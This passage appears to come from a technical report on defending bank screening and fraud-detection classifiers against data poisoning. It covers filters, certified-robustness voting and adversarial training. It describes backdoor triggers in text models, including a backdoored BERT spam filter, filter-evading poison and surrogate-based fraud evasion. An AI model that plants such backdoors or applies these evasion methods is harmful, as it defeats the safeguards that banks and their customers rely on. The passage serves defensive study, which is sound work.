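BadLLM-TG, which Zhang and colleagues developed, tries to identify the attacker's trigger and doesn't remove any records. It trains a model on the poisoned data and finds the 5% of examples on which the model's confidence varied most early in training. The most common label among them is probably the attacker's target. A large language model then reads texts with that label, proposes a pattern they might share, and adds it to texts with other labels. If the classifier switches to the target label, the guess is good. If not, the language model revises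 it. In one example, it identified the trigger, "cf", within three rounds.

The program then adds the pattern to the whole training set, keeps the recorded labels and retrains, so that the pattern no longer predicts the target. On average this worked better than the other four defences in the study, but it can reduce accuracy, which fell from 90.6% to 70.3% on film reviews with a sentence-structure trigger. The accuracy on offensive posts is listed as 89.54% for three different triggers, which may be a copying error.

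| Method | Data and poisoned share | Attack success before | Attack success after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Images, 1% | 15% to 100% | 0% to 5% | 270 to 505 clean images removed; accuracy down 0.3 to 5.1 points |
| Zhao and Wressnegger | Images, 5% | 95% to 100% | 1.8% on average | Over 40% of the data left out; accuracy almost unchanged |
| Layek and colleagues, word trigger | Hindi text, 10% | 53% on average | 23% with the best model | About 5% of clean text removed by design |
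| Layek and colleagues, sentence trigger | Hindi text, 10% | 62% on average | 26% with the best model | The same |
| Zhang and colleagues | English text, 20% | 93.3% on average | 14.3% on average | Accuracy down 3.2 points on average |

The rows describe different attacks and data, so they don't rank the methods.

### Fifty poisoned records in 50,000

Suppose 50 of a bank's 50,000 training records are poisoned, and a filter catches 90% of the poisoned records and wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones. It flags 45 poisoned records and 999 of the 49,950 clean ones. Only about one in 23 flagged records is poisoned, even though the filter has a high detection rate and a low false-positive rate.

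Reviewing the 1,044 suspect records would take 87 hours at five minutes each. Half of them would be poisoned only if the filter wrongly flagged no more than 0.09% of honest records. SAGE wrongly removed roughly 0.5% to 1% of the clean images in its main test. At that rate, only 9% to 15% of the records it flagged in a set like this one would be poisoned.

Requiring two filters to flag a record before treating it as suspect would help a great deal if their errors were independent. A second filter with the same error rates would then leave about 40 poisoned and 20 honest suspects. In practice, both filters are likely to flag the same unusual but honest records, so the number of honest suspects would be higher.

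The five poisoned records that the filter misses may also be enough for the attack to work. In the SpamBayes formula with the earlier settings, a trigger that appears only in *N* poisoned "clean" texts has a score of 0.5/(1 + *N*). Cutting *N* from 50 to 5 raises the score from 0.01 to 0.08, which is still strong evidence that a text is clean. A filter that catches 90% of the poisoned records may therefore remove less than 90% of the danger, although larger models may need more examples to learn a trigger.

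### Poison placed to pass the filter

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) argues that filters look effective mainly because researchers test them against attackers who don't try to evade them. Of the five common filters in the study, two measured distance from the class averages, one measured distance from the nearest neighbours, one removed records that a trained model fitted badly, and one removed records that didn't fit the main patterns in the data. None of the older attacks tested got past these filters.

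In one set of experiments, researchers designed attacks with the filters in mind. The attacker could add poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data, and the defender discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class. The error rate still rose from 3% to 24% on a set of Enron emails, where the attacker could add about 124 messages, and from 12% to 29% on film reviews.

The attacks place poisoned records close together, so each one looks normal to a neighbour filter because its neighbours are also poison. They also exploit filters based on class averages, which hardly move when an attacker adds 3% poisoned data. The attacker can therefore work out those filters' cutoffs in advance and search for the most harmful records that will pass. Koh and colleagues proved that clustering the poison needn't weaken the attack. For two common kinds of linear classifier, and filters whose permitted region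 has no dents or holes, two distinct records, one in each class and repeated as needed, can have the same effect as any more varied set. Deleting exact duplicates doesn't stop the attack, because the attacker can vary the copies slightly.

Such attacks would be harder to carry out undetected in practice, but filtering is still not a complete defence. The attacker in these tests knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, which few outsiders would know. The poisoned texts were lists of word counts that might not form a sentence, so a person could have spotted many of them. A 24% error rate would also be obvious if the model were tested on trusted data before release. But an attacker who wants only one company's payments to pass would not cause such an obvious failure, and Koh and colleagues say that most of their methods also work for narrower targets. In payment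 fraud, a person may not spot poisoned transactions either, because they can look entirely normal.

Later results support the objection but also show that some filters are harder to beat. Zhao and Wressnegger tested their defence against Adaptive Blend, a backdoor designed to make poisoned data resemble honest data inside the model. On one image set, it succeeded 60% to 96% of the time against four of five earlier defences, but 5.7% of the time against theirs. They also attacked their own method by giving random labels to some of the poisoned images, so the network would learn them more slowly. With half the labels randomised, seven backdoors succeeded 9% to 30% of the time despite the defence. Without the defence, these weakened attacks succeeded 33% to 79% of the time, so the attacker had to give up much of the attack's effectiveness to avoid detection.

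Han and colleagues didn't test adaptive attacks, but they point out that an attacker could make the poisoned examples less alike. Making them more alike works better against a neighbour filter, so an attacker may find it hard to evade both kinds of filter at once. None of these studies tested that combination, so a team shouldn't count on it. Some training methods instead limit the effect of a few bad records without trying to find them.

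### Rare but genuine cases

The 999 honest records flagged in the earlier example would not be a random sample. Suppose 200 of the bank's 50,000 records contain Turkish spellings of Arabic names, and an outlier filter flags 120 of them because they look unlike the rest. The overall false-flag rate would still be 2%, but deleting the flagged records would remove 60% of the examples for a group that screening software already handles badly.

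Records of new laundering patterns are at even greater risk of being deleted by mistake. The first dozen cases look unlike earlier laundering, and their nearest neighbours may be payments that analysts cleared before anyone recognised the pattern. Both outlier and neighbour filters would therefore tend to flag the correct escalations. If the team deletes them, the next classifier learns that the pattern is harmless, which is the result a launderer would want from poisoning it. An attacker might also cause such deletions on purpose. Koh and colleagues mention poison that makes a filter discard especially useful honest records, but they don't test it.

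The choice of trusted examples affects how much clean data SAGE removes. Han and colleagues report that it removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images when they picked the trusted clean examples at random, compared with 180 to 220 when they took the same number from each class. Their main results give 270 to 505 for the balanced choice, which doesn't match, but the difference is large either way. A bank's trusted set should therefore include confirmed examples of unusual names and recent laundering methods, even though they are rare in the training data.

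A filter should quarantine suspect records, not delete them. A reviewer can then correct a false label and return the record to the training set. Correctly labelled poison is harder to catch, because a reviewer who checks only the label will approve it. Grouping suspect records by source, analyst or odd phrase helps, since 30 articles with the same meaningless word are suspicious even if each label is right. The team should also count the suspect records from each language and type of case. If one language or type supplies far more than its share, the filter may be detecting that trait instead of poison.

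### Retraining and comparing

The team then trains one classifier on the original data and another on the cleaned data, repeating each several times because results can vary between runs. It should compare them on a trusted test set collected separately from the training stream, because contaminated test data hid the attack in Kaspersky's experiments.

Overall accuracy may barely change even when the cleaning has worked. Correcting the 20 false clearances on the trading company would raise its score from 0.25 back to 0.75, but would affect very few of the bank's other decisions. A list of every case where the two classifiers disagree is more useful. If most of the disagreements involve one customer, or texts that share a phrase, the team has good reason to check where the suspect records came from. If the main change is that the cleaned version misses more Turkish spellings, the filter has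 probably removed honest data, and the team should put those records back and retrain.

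## Proving that a few poisoned records cannot change a decision

A filter can miss some poisoned records, so a defender also needs to know how many a decision can withstand. For a given test case, the certified radius against poisoning is the largest number of training records an attacker could corrupt without changing the decision.

The toy monitor learned the average of ten labels, six of them "escalated", and raises an alert if the average is at least 0.5. Flipping one "escalated" label lowers the average to 0.5, which still raises an alert. Flipping another lowers it to 0.4, which does not, so the radius is one flipped label. If an attacker can only add cleared alerts, the radius is two added alerts. Because the radius depends on the kind of corruption, it means little unless that kind is stated.

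Checking every possible way to poison the data is infeasible for a real classifier. With 50,000 records, there are more than a billion ways to flip just two labels, and checking each one would require retraining the classifier.

### Splitting the data and voting

The best-known solution is partition aggregation, which Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, applied to neural networks.

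1. Assign each training record to one of *k* groups, using a rule that depends only on the record itself.
2. Train a separate model on each group.
3. Have every model judge the new case, and take the majority vote.

An added or deleted record affects one group, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 100 models vote 80 to 20 to flag a payment. Each vote that the attacker turns takes one from "flag" and gives one to "clear", which narrows the gap of 60 by two. After 30 turned votes, the result is 50 to 50. The radius is 30 if ties go to "flag", and 29 if they go to "clear". In general, it is half the vote margin, rounded down:

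radius = ⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*) / 2⌋

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and *t* is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. Thirty labels out of 50,000 is 0.06%.

Rewriting a record can count as two changes, because the new version may be assigned to a different group from the old one. The same vote then withstands only 15 rewritten records. A flipped label counts as one change if the assignment rule ignores labels.

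Ghitu and Wicker (2026) point out in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* that the data doesn't have to be clean at the start. If up to 30 of the bank's labels are already false, correcting them would not change the decision reached by the 80-to-20 vote.

The groups must stay completely separate. Levine and Feizi sort the records and fix the random settings so that the same group always produces the same model. They also corrected an earlier program that had calculated image-scaling constants from the whole training set. A bank could make a similar mistake by running a sanitization filter on all its records before splitting them. One poisoned record might then change which clean records the filter removes from many groups, so the bank should filter each group separately.

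Using more models (*k*) allows a larger radius, up to *k*/2, but each model learns from fewer records. Levine and Feizi's results show how much this can reduce accuracy. In their results, the median radius is the number of changes at which half of all test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

| Training images | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|
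| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 added or deleted images |
| The same | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| The same | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| The same | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |
| Photographs, if only labels can be false | 50 | 90.9% | 25 flipped labels |
| The same | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

In the last two rows, every model could use features learned from all the photographs without using their labels. This works much better, but it assumes that the attacker can't tamper with the photographs themselves.

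The vote also protects against backdoors, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), as long as the trigger would not change the decision of models trained on clean data. In *TextGuard*, Pei, Jia and colleagues (2023) designed a version for text that splits up the words of each training text, so that a short trigger reaches only a few models. Its guarantee holds only if the trigger is below a certain length.

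### Splitting by customer or analyst

One corrupt analyst may supply hundreds of labels. If the bank splits its data by record, those labels can reach all 100 models, and a radius of 30 labels does not protect the decision. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, give a more general rule. The defender multiplies the number of groups one corrupted object can affect by the number of corrupted objects. The decision is safe if the result is no larger than half the vote margin.

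The bank can apply the guarantee to analysts instead of individual records. If all of an analyst's labels go to the same group of training data, that analyst can change only one model's vote. An 80-to-20 vote then withstands 30 corrupt analysts, however many labels each falsifies. But a bank with 40 analysts can train at most 40 models this way, so no decision can be guaranteed against more than 20 corrupt analysts.

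Splitting the records by customer limits what one customer can do with misleading payments, though a launderer with 31 accounts in different names may count as 31 customers. It also limits what the classifier can learn. All 40 alerts on the trading company from the earlier example would go to one model, so a corrupt analyst's false clearances could change only one vote. But the other 99 models would not learn from the correct escalations, and would have to classify the company by what it has in common with other customers.

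### Measuring how hard each model is to change

The standard radius is calculated as if one bad label could change any model's vote, which is very pessimistic for a model trained on thousands of labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) presents EnsembleCert, a method that instead uses the number of label flips each model can withstand.

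Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2 and ties go to the original winner. The standard radius is 3, because the attacker has to change four votes. If the four easiest models to change need 10, 15, 25 and 30 flips, the smallest successful attack takes 80 flips, so the radius is 79 flips. With more than two classes, the attacker can also move votes to a third class, so the software searches for the combination that needs the fewest flips.

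A companion method, ScaLabelCert, calculates how many labels must be flipped to change each model's decision. It relies on a result that an extremely wide neural network behaves like a much simpler classifier, which compares the new case with every training record and adds up their contributions. In the versions that ScaLabelCert covers, flipping a label reverses that record's contribution and leaves the others alone, so the attacker does best by flipping the labels that support the decision most. If the contributions are 5, 4, 3, 2, −1 and −3, the total is 10. Flipping the label that contributes 5 lowers the total to 0, a tie, and then flipping the one that contributes 4 lowers it to −8, which changes the decision.

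Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that EnsembleCert can increase the median number of flipped labels certified by up to 26.5% with one-hundredth as many models. In that test, on the same collection of 50,000 photographs, ten models certified a median of 219 flipped labels, while 1,000 models of the same type and with the same settings certified 173. The result doesn't show that ten models beat the best that heavy splitting can do, because Levine and Feizi's 1,000 models, which were of another type, reached 392 by a stricter measure.

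The gain also depended on strong regularisation, a training setting that limits the influence of individual records. With weak regularisation, a few flips could change a model's vote, so EnsembleCert added little, and using more models gave a larger radius. In another test, a single strongly regularised model trained on all the photographs kept some decisions certified against up to 1,000 flips, twice the maximum for a standard vote of 1,000 models. Splitting the data may therefore waste some of the robustness that a well-chosen model already has.

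All these tests used images. The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, although the error shrinks as a network gets wider. A bank could not simply apply the calculation to a fine-tuned BERT, but it does apply to classifiers that weigh the labels of similar past cases, which is a plausible design for reviewing alerts.

### Label smoothing and gradient bounds

Label smoothing, in this context, means flipping every training label with probability *q*, training a classifier on the result, and taking the consensus over many such classifiers. (An unrelated training technique has the same name.) If the noisy classifiers nearly all agree, a few more flips can't change the consensus. For linear classifiers, software can calculate this without training them all. In the version that Mohgaonkar and colleagues use, the radius is

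ln(4*p*(1 − *p*)) / (2(1 − 2*q*) ln(*q*/(1 − *q*))), rounded down

where *p* is an upper limit on the chance that the noise changes the decision to another class. With *p* at 1%, the radius is 0 for *q* = 10% and 19 for *q* = 40%. Adding noise increases the radius only if the classifiers still agree, and with 40% of the labels flipped they often won't. Levine and Feizi give 175 flips as this method's median on the photographs, less than half of what their own method achieved.

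Gradient bounds need only one model and no added noise. Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps. After each step, the method in *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) calculates a range for each weight that covers every value an allowed attack could produce. If all the models within the final ranges give the same decision, no allowed attack could have changed it.

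Each step starts from the ranges left by the previous one, so errors build up over a long training run. The ranges also include combinations of weights that no real attack could produce. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that the guarantees can become useless within a few steps, especially with more than two classes.

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, avoid this build-up by treating the attack, the whole training run and the final decision as one optimisation problem. The answer is exact, but they have solved the problem only for small linear models, and the answer holds for only one set of starting weights and one order of the training records.

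### Linear classifiers

Many screening systems, such as the older OpenSanctions matcher, still resemble linear classifiers. Gupta and colleagues measure the robustness of linear classifiers by the smallest number of label flips after which some linear classifier could fit every training label and also give the target case the attacker's answer. They proved that this number is hard to compute exactly.

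For a small dataset, an optimisation program can find the smallest number of flipped labels that could change a decision. For a larger one, Gupta and colleagues divide the records into parts, solve each part separately and add the results. The sum can't exceed the true number, because a classifier that fits all the altered data must also fit each part. In one set of thousands of handwritten digits, flipping two labels was enough to allow a classifier to read a particular "0" as a "4".

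A low number is a warning, and the program identifies the labels involved so analysts can check those first. But a high number doesn't guarantee that a bank's classifier is safe, because ordinary training rarely fits every label and the classifier could give the attacker's answer after fewer label flips.

### Do these guarantees suit screening?

Splitting works badly when the important cases are rare. Suppose 500 of a bank's 50,000 records deserve escalation. Each of 100 models would learn from about five of them, but if the bank used 1,000 models, about 600 would see none and would probably clear everything. The vote could then clear a criminal almost unanimously, with a very large certified radius.

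Gosch and colleagues saw this collapse in accuracy on Cora-ML, a network dataset with few labels, where a single model was about 79% accurate and a vote of 80 models only about 40%. To address this, they had each model predict labels for more records, using only its own group's labels, and then train on those predictions too. This made the vote much more accurate while keeping the groups separate. However, the predicted labels may be least reliable for a new laundering pattern with few known examples.

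Perhaps no defense can overcome the shortage of examples. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a classifier needs *n* clean records to get a case right, a training set of *N* records can tolerate only about *N*/*n* poisoned ones. Suppose a classifier needs ten examples of a pattern that appears in one record in 1,000. It then needs about 10,000 records, and a set of 50,000 could tolerate roughly five poisoned ones. If the conjecture holds, partition aggregation is already within a constant factor of the best possible method.

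A bank can make misses harder to cause by lowering the threshold for flagging, as in the vote over thinned-out copies of a text. If 20 of 100 votes are enough to flag a payment, a payment with 80 votes for "flag" is still flagged after an attacker changes 60 of them, instead of 30. But the attacker then needs to change only ten votes to cause a false alarm on an innocent payment that already has ten votes for "flag".

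Voting may also require thousands of models and far more data than a single classifier, according to *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024). Training need not take most of the computation, since each model sees only a small share of the records. Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned 500 copies of a small language model, on 100 examples each, to choose the right software tool for a request. Training and setting up all 500 took under two hours on one graphics processor. The median radius was 249 of 50,000 records, almost the maximum.

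One answer from the models took 150 seconds on a single processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for the original model. At that speed, screening 10,000 articles a day would need more than 17 processors running around the clock. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the vote about six times faster, but lowered its accuracy from 67% to 54% and the median radius to 163.

All 500 copies also started from the same pretrained model, and the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. If that model had a backdoor, every copy could inherit it and the vote could be unanimously wrong. The same applies to the shared image features in Levine and Feizi's label-flipping tests and in EnsembleCert. A bank that downloads a pretrained text encoder, the part of a classifier that turns words into numbers, has to secure the encoder by other means.

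None of these voting experiments used a bank's customer or payment records. The closest to screening is Gupta and Krishna's (2023) test on Enron emails, in *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*. They planted a backdoor that made a BERT spam filter pass 99.9% of spam containing the trigger. A vote of five models still passed 60.2%, while a vote of 100 passed 12.9%. Accuracy on ordinary mail fell from 99.4% to 95.5%, a large drop for a filter that handles mostly innocent messages. Gupta and Krishna tested one kind of attack and did not calculate certificates, so a different attack might get more spam through.

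Voting can help even when the number of poisoned records far exceeds the certified limit. In another of Ghitu and Wicker's tests, the attacker corrupted 10% of the data used to train a language model on human preferences. A vote of 20 models can't guarantee its decision when more than ten records are corrupted, but it cut the attack's success rate from 48.9% to 5.7% in the case where the single model was most vulnerable.

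A bank that wants to try this could start with about ten models, each trained on labels from different analysts, and run them alongside its existing classifier. With only ten models, each has more of the rare cases to learn from than it would in a larger set. If nine models flag a company's payments and one always clears them, the bank knows which analysts' labels to review first.

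## Attacks on fraud and money-laundering detectors

A transaction classifier usually scores a payment using features that combine it with the account's history, whereas a text classifier scores the words the attacker wrote. The bank computes these features and assigns the labels, so attackers have only indirect control over both. Even so, a fraud that goes undetected can change the next version of the classifier.

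### Features that depend on past payments

Researchers at the Politecnico di Milano studied these attacks with real payments from an Italian bank. In one study, they started from 174 features, such as the number of payments to the same recipient in the past day and the average amount sent from the same internet address over 30 days. An attack designed for images would change each feature separately, so it might produce a count of three payments in the past day but only one in the past week, which is impossible for real payments.

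In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020) also considered an insider who could write feature values directly into the bank's system. With this access, a gradient attack succeeded 99.3% of the time against its target model, but only 16.1% of the time against a different one. *FraudBench* (2026), a set of standard tests for fraud detectors, reports feasible attacks separately from unrestricted ones. A bank should ask for the same separation in any test report it receives.

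### Practising on a surrogate

In Carminati and colleagues' main attack, which worked with raw payments, the attacker had taken over customers' online accounts and could see a month of each victim's payments. The attacker also had an older set of the bank's payments, from 2012–13, and used it to train a surrogate model of the bank's detector. For each candidate fraud, the attacker computed the features and submitted the payment only if the surrogate classified it as legitimate. The recipient was always new to the victim, so the attacker could freely choose only the amount and the time.

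The bank's detectors were trained on payments from 2014–15. Both sets were free of known frauds, so the researchers added synthetic ones, which made up about 1% of the total. The attacker knew nothing about the detector. The table compares the share of ordinary synthetic frauds that each detector missed in validation with the share of submitted attack payments that got past it.

| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | Attack payments passed |
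|---|---|---|
| Random forest (a vote of many decision trees) | 3.8% | 60–63% |
| XGBoost (trees that correct each other's errors) | 6.4% | 80–87% |
| Active learning (a random forest plus a search for unusual payments) | 10.3% | 54–84% |
| Neural network | 13.3% | 85–89% |
| Logistic regression | 53.8% | 98–100% |
| Banksealer, the bank's own system | 88.5% | 75–95% |

Carminati and colleagues report an evasion rate of 60% to 100%, although the rate in one of their tests was as low as 45%. The top of that range is less alarming given that logistic regression missed over half of ordinary frauds even without an attack. Banksealer missed about as many frauds with an attacker as without one. The random forest provides the clearest evidence that the attack worked, since its miss rate rose from 3.8% to at least 60%.

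A thief who makes several payments has to get all of them past the detector. The random forest caught at least one payment in 68% to 93% of the victims' accounts, so the attack was risky even though most individual payments passed. Knowing the detector's features or having its training data helped the attacker very little, but an attacker with full knowledge of the system was never caught.

The main obstacle for an attacker is getting data to train the surrogate. Carminati and colleagues call a banking dataset very difficult to obtain, and *FRAUD-RLA* (2025) considers surrogate attacks on card-fraud detectors extremely hard to carry out for the same reason. Both Milan datasets came from one bank, which probably made the surrogate more accurate than a thief could expect. A bank should therefore treat old transaction files as sensitive for security as well as privacy.

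### Frauds that become training data

A fraud that passes can help later frauds in two ways. Suppose a detector flags any payment above three times the customer's average. A customer has made ten payments of €200, so the limit is €600. A fraud of €550 passes and joins the customer's history, which raises the average to €232 and the limit to €695 without changing the classifier. If the bank then retrains on the fraud as a legitimate payment, the next version may also learn a looser rule for other customers. In that case, the evasion has also poisoned the training data, without the attacker changing any labels.

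Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) tested this loop in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, using payments from the same bank and periods. They added synthetic frauds because the data contained very few real ones. The attacker trained a surrogate on the 2012–13 data and attacked six detectors trained on the 2014–15 data. Each attack had 30 randomly chosen victims and lasted up to two months, while the bank retrained its detector every one or two weeks. The attacker raised the amounts as payments got through. If the detector caught a fraud, the bank froze that victim's account.

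The researchers tested attackers with three levels of knowledge. The black-box attacker had only the victims' past payments and the old dataset. The gray-box attacker also knew the features and the retraining schedule, and the white-box attacker knew everything. The researchers ran each combination three times and averaged the results.

Attacks made with limited knowledge were costly even though the bank detected most of them. Paladini and colleagues report that it detected 55% to 91% of victims, although their detailed results include a rate as low as 53%. Average losses ranged from €41,995 to €388,342 per attack, or about €1,400 to €12,900 per victim. The white-box attacker was never detected and stole up to €1,029,231.

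The attacks poisoned very little of the data. The reported rates work out to roughly 55 to 114 accepted frauds per limited-knowledge attack, or at most 0.024% of the payments. A bank that looked only at the poisoned share of its data would have seen no reason to worry.

Paladini and colleagues did not test a bank that never retrained, so it is less clear how much of the damage came from retraining. The attack benefited from both the altered customer histories and the altered classifier. Weekly and fortnightly retraining generally led to similar losses, so the histories may have mattered as much as the classifier. A bank that stopped retraining would remove only the effect of the altered classifier, and its detector would become outdated as customers' habits changed.

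In *AdvBench*, a 2022–23 Milan thesis, Biarese ran similar simulations with other attack methods. Attackers who used gradients stole far less than those who used only the surrogate's decisions, except when they knew everything about the detector. Biarese attributes the difference to a less accurate surrogate. The result fits the earlier argument that real attackers have little reason to compute gradients.

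### Why outlier filters failed

Paladini and colleagues tried two outlier filters on the training data. One measured each payment's distance from neighbouring payments, and the other used a neural network that learns to reconstruct normal payments and reconstructs unusual ones poorly. Neither helped consistently. When the attacker had limited knowledge, average losses ranged from 32% lower to 46% higher than with no filter.

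The filters screened for unusual payments, but the attacker had chosen amounts and times to match each victim's habits. The surrogate had also rejected about nine out of ten proposed frauds, so the most unusual ones never reached the bank. Filters for falsified labels were also poorly suited, because the bank itself had assigned the wrong labels by its normal procedure.

Paladini and colleagues think the swings in losses came from the random choice of victims. If so, chance alone could change an average loss by 30% or more, and smaller differences between defences in this study are weak evidence that one works better than another.

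### Training on simulated frauds

Their own defence adapts adversarial training to payments.

1. Train a preliminary detector on trusted data.
2. Pick genuine payments at random. Keep the amount and time, which a thief can imitate, and change details that a thief usually can't, such as the recipient and the internet address.
3. Recompute the features and keep the simulated frauds that the preliminary detector passes.
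4. Put these into the training data in place of the original payments, label them as fraud, and train the final detector.

The bank repeats this at every retraining and includes follow-up frauds against the same simulated victims. The table shows average losses per attack when the attacker knew nothing about the detector. The false-positive rates are from before the defence.

| Detector | Legitimate payments flagged | Loss without the defence | Loss with it |
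|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | 9.4% | €52,816 | €49,463 |
| Random forest | 7.3% | €54,713 | €3,836 |
| XGBoost | 5.0% | €186,672 | €1,330 |
| Logistic regression | 4.9% | €256,465 | €62,960 |
| Neural network | 4.6% | €266,840 | €113,868 |
| Support vector machine (another linear classifier) | 4.4% | €290,799 | €24,991 |

Without the defence, detectors that flagged more legitimate payments lost less money, and this holds throughout the table. The random forest and active learning may therefore appear robust partly because their thresholds were stricter. Few banks could investigate 7% of all legitimate payments, and the 2020 study by Carminati and colleagues assumed that a bank could inspect about 1%.

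The defence clearly worked for most detectors. Paladini and colleagues say it cut losses by 31.89% to 95.55% in the harder limited-knowledge cases, but the lower figure is a mistake. In their detailed results, it is an increase in losses from one test of the active-learning detector. For the other five detectors, losses fell by 45% to 100%. XGBoost stopped the attack completely in four of the six limited-knowledge settings.

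False positives rose by between 13.37% and 82.72%, depending on the detector. A detector that wrongly flags 5,000 of every 100,000 legitimate payments would therefore produce about 670 to 4,140 more false alerts.

The defence mainly stopped the first fraud against each victim. Once one fraud had passed, the attacker could often keep raising the amounts, and against the support vector machine, weekly theft sometimes grew faster than without the defence. The white-box attacker was still almost never detected, although average losses fell by 18% to 84%. Standard adversarial training from image recognition did not consistently help, probably because it prepares a detector for changes that don't occur in real payments.

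### Redirecting payments in a network

A thief's payment may look unusual for the account holder, but laundering often shows up only in the connections between accounts. In *Adversarial Robustness of Multigraph Neural Networks*, a July 2026 thesis at Delft University of Technology, Heijmans studied detectors that use these connections.

The thesis represents payments as a multigraph, a network that can have several links between the same two accounts. If one account pays another three times, the multigraph has three links, each with its own amount and date, whereas a simple graph would merge them into one. This matters because three payments from one sender can mean something very different from one payment from each of three senders.

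The detector is a graph neural network. It gives each account a list of numbers and updates them in rounds, using the numbers of the accounts that paid it or received money from it. After six rounds, an account's numbers reflect accounts up to six payments away. Heijmans trained the detector to recognise whether an account belonged to any of 11 patterns, such as receiving money from many senders or sending money that returns to it after two to six payments.

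The attacker could redirect a limited share of payments to different recipients, but couldn't change who sent them or how many there were. These limits were set because a launderer can choose where to send the next payment but can't erase a settled one. The attacker knew everything about the detector and used gradients to decide which payments to redirect.

Heijmans measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, a score that combines precision and recall across all thresholds. The average score over the 11 patterns fell from 99% to 80% when the attacker could redirect 10% of payments. Redirecting the same number at random lowered it less. Scores for loops of five and six payments fell most, from nearly 100% to below 65%. Scores for patterns based on outgoing payments hardly changed, because the senders stayed the same.

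Counting short loops in its network would give a bank little protection against such an attack. Heijmans added a penalty for changing the number of two- and three-payment loops. A small penalty removed nearly all of the change and left the attack about as damaging as before.

Adversarial training raised the score under the 10% attack from 80% to about 88% and kept it near 99% on unaltered data. Training against attacks that redirected only 0.5% of payments gave most of the benefit. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) warns that such training can still reduce accuracy on ordinary data, and recommends tracking missed cases and false positives with and without an attack.

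These percentages are not estimates of how much laundering a bank would miss. The data are synthetic, with 8,192 accounts and about 49,000 payments in each network, and the labels mark patterns rather than crimes. An attacker who redirects 10% of all payments controls far more of the network than a launderer is likely to. But a launderer needs to hide only a few accounts, and the thesis didn't test attacks aimed at specific accounts.

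Some of the measured drop may also come from outdated labels. If the attacker redirects one payment in a five-payment loop, the loop no longer exists. Heijmans's formulas still score the detector against the original labels, and the thesis doesn't mention recalculating them. A detector that correctly stopped flagging an account in that loop would then get a lower score. The same problem arises when an altered text has lost its original meaning. Redirecting a payment is a successful evasion only if the money still ends up where the launderer needs it.

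### From fraud to money laundering

The survey *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026) lists poisoned transactions as a threat to both fraud and money-laundering detectors. The Milan studies tested only fraud detectors. The most important difference between detecting fraud and detecting money laundering is how a bank discovers its mistakes.

*On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) explains that investigators can check only a limited number of alerts, and that a bank learns about missed frauds when customers report them, perhaps several days later. Some customers rarely check their statements. In Paladini and colleagues' simulations, however, no victim complained in two months, and only the detector could stop an attack. A real bank would probably have corrected some of the labels before retraining, so the simulated losses are likely too high for fraud.

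The same assumption is more realistic for money laundering. The sender and recipient may both be part of the scheme, in which case neither has a reason to complain, and a payment the detector misses can keep its "legitimate" label indefinitely. The retraining loop could therefore do more lasting damage to a laundering detector than to a fraud detector, although none of these experiments tested that.

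If a bank refuses to open an account because its detector flagged the applicant, it never finds out whether the applicant would have committed fraud. According to *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022), banks commonly use such cases as examples of fraud in later training. If the detector flagged an innocent applicant, the next version then learns to flag similar people. A defence that raises false positives, such as training on simulated frauds, could make this worse unless analysts check the refused cases before the bank trains on them.

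The Milan defence is also unlikely to work against laundering without major changes. It relies on details that a thief can't easily copy, such as the victim's internet address and usual recipients. A launderer uses their own account and device, can pay the same partners for years, and doesn't have to imitate anyone's habits. The simulations would have to include whole laundering schemes across several accounts, and they would protect only against similar schemes.

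For fraud, a bank could wait until customers have had time to complain before it uses recent payments as legitimate examples, but its detector would then adapt more slowly to new frauds. Waiting helps much less with laundering, and reviewing a random sample of unflagged payments would find very little. If one payment in 10,000 is criminal, investigators would have to check about 10,000 to find one. They would do better to start from confirmed cases, trace earlier payments through the same accounts, and correct the labels on those payments before the next retraining.

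## Releasing, monitoring and auditing a screening classifier

Each retrained classifier may have learned from poisoned records, or may be worse than the old one at recognising some kinds of case. A bank therefore needs to compare the two versions before release and be able to restore the old one if the new one fails in use.

### Testing on a trusted set

Bursztein recommends a "golden dataset", a trusted set of attacks and normal content that a new classifier must classify accurately before launch. For screening, it could include confirmed matches to listed people, confirmed criminal payments, innocent lookalikes and the evasions that testers used to get past earlier versions. The people who train the classifier shouldn't be able to edit this set or use it for tuning.

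Before running the study, Huyut recorded cryptographic hashes of its hypotheses and pass marks. These are short codes that change if anyone edits the file. A bank can do the same with its release limits, so nobody can relax them unnoticed after seeing the results.

The test should cover the whole pipeline, because an improvement in one part can be lost in the next. In Huyut's study, adding the second matcher raised alerts on 22 more listed people. But the date rule also cleared any alert with a spelling score below 85, which removed nearly all the new alerts, so only two more listed people reached level 2.

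Two rules can create the same workload but differ greatly in how many listed people they miss, so a manager who sees only workload figures could think them equivalent. Huyut also tried a stricter rule that escalated an alert only when the birth dates matched exactly. It sent as many innocent customers to level 2 as the ordinary date rule, but it missed 49% of the listed people who had raised an alert.

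### When the average improves and one group gets worse

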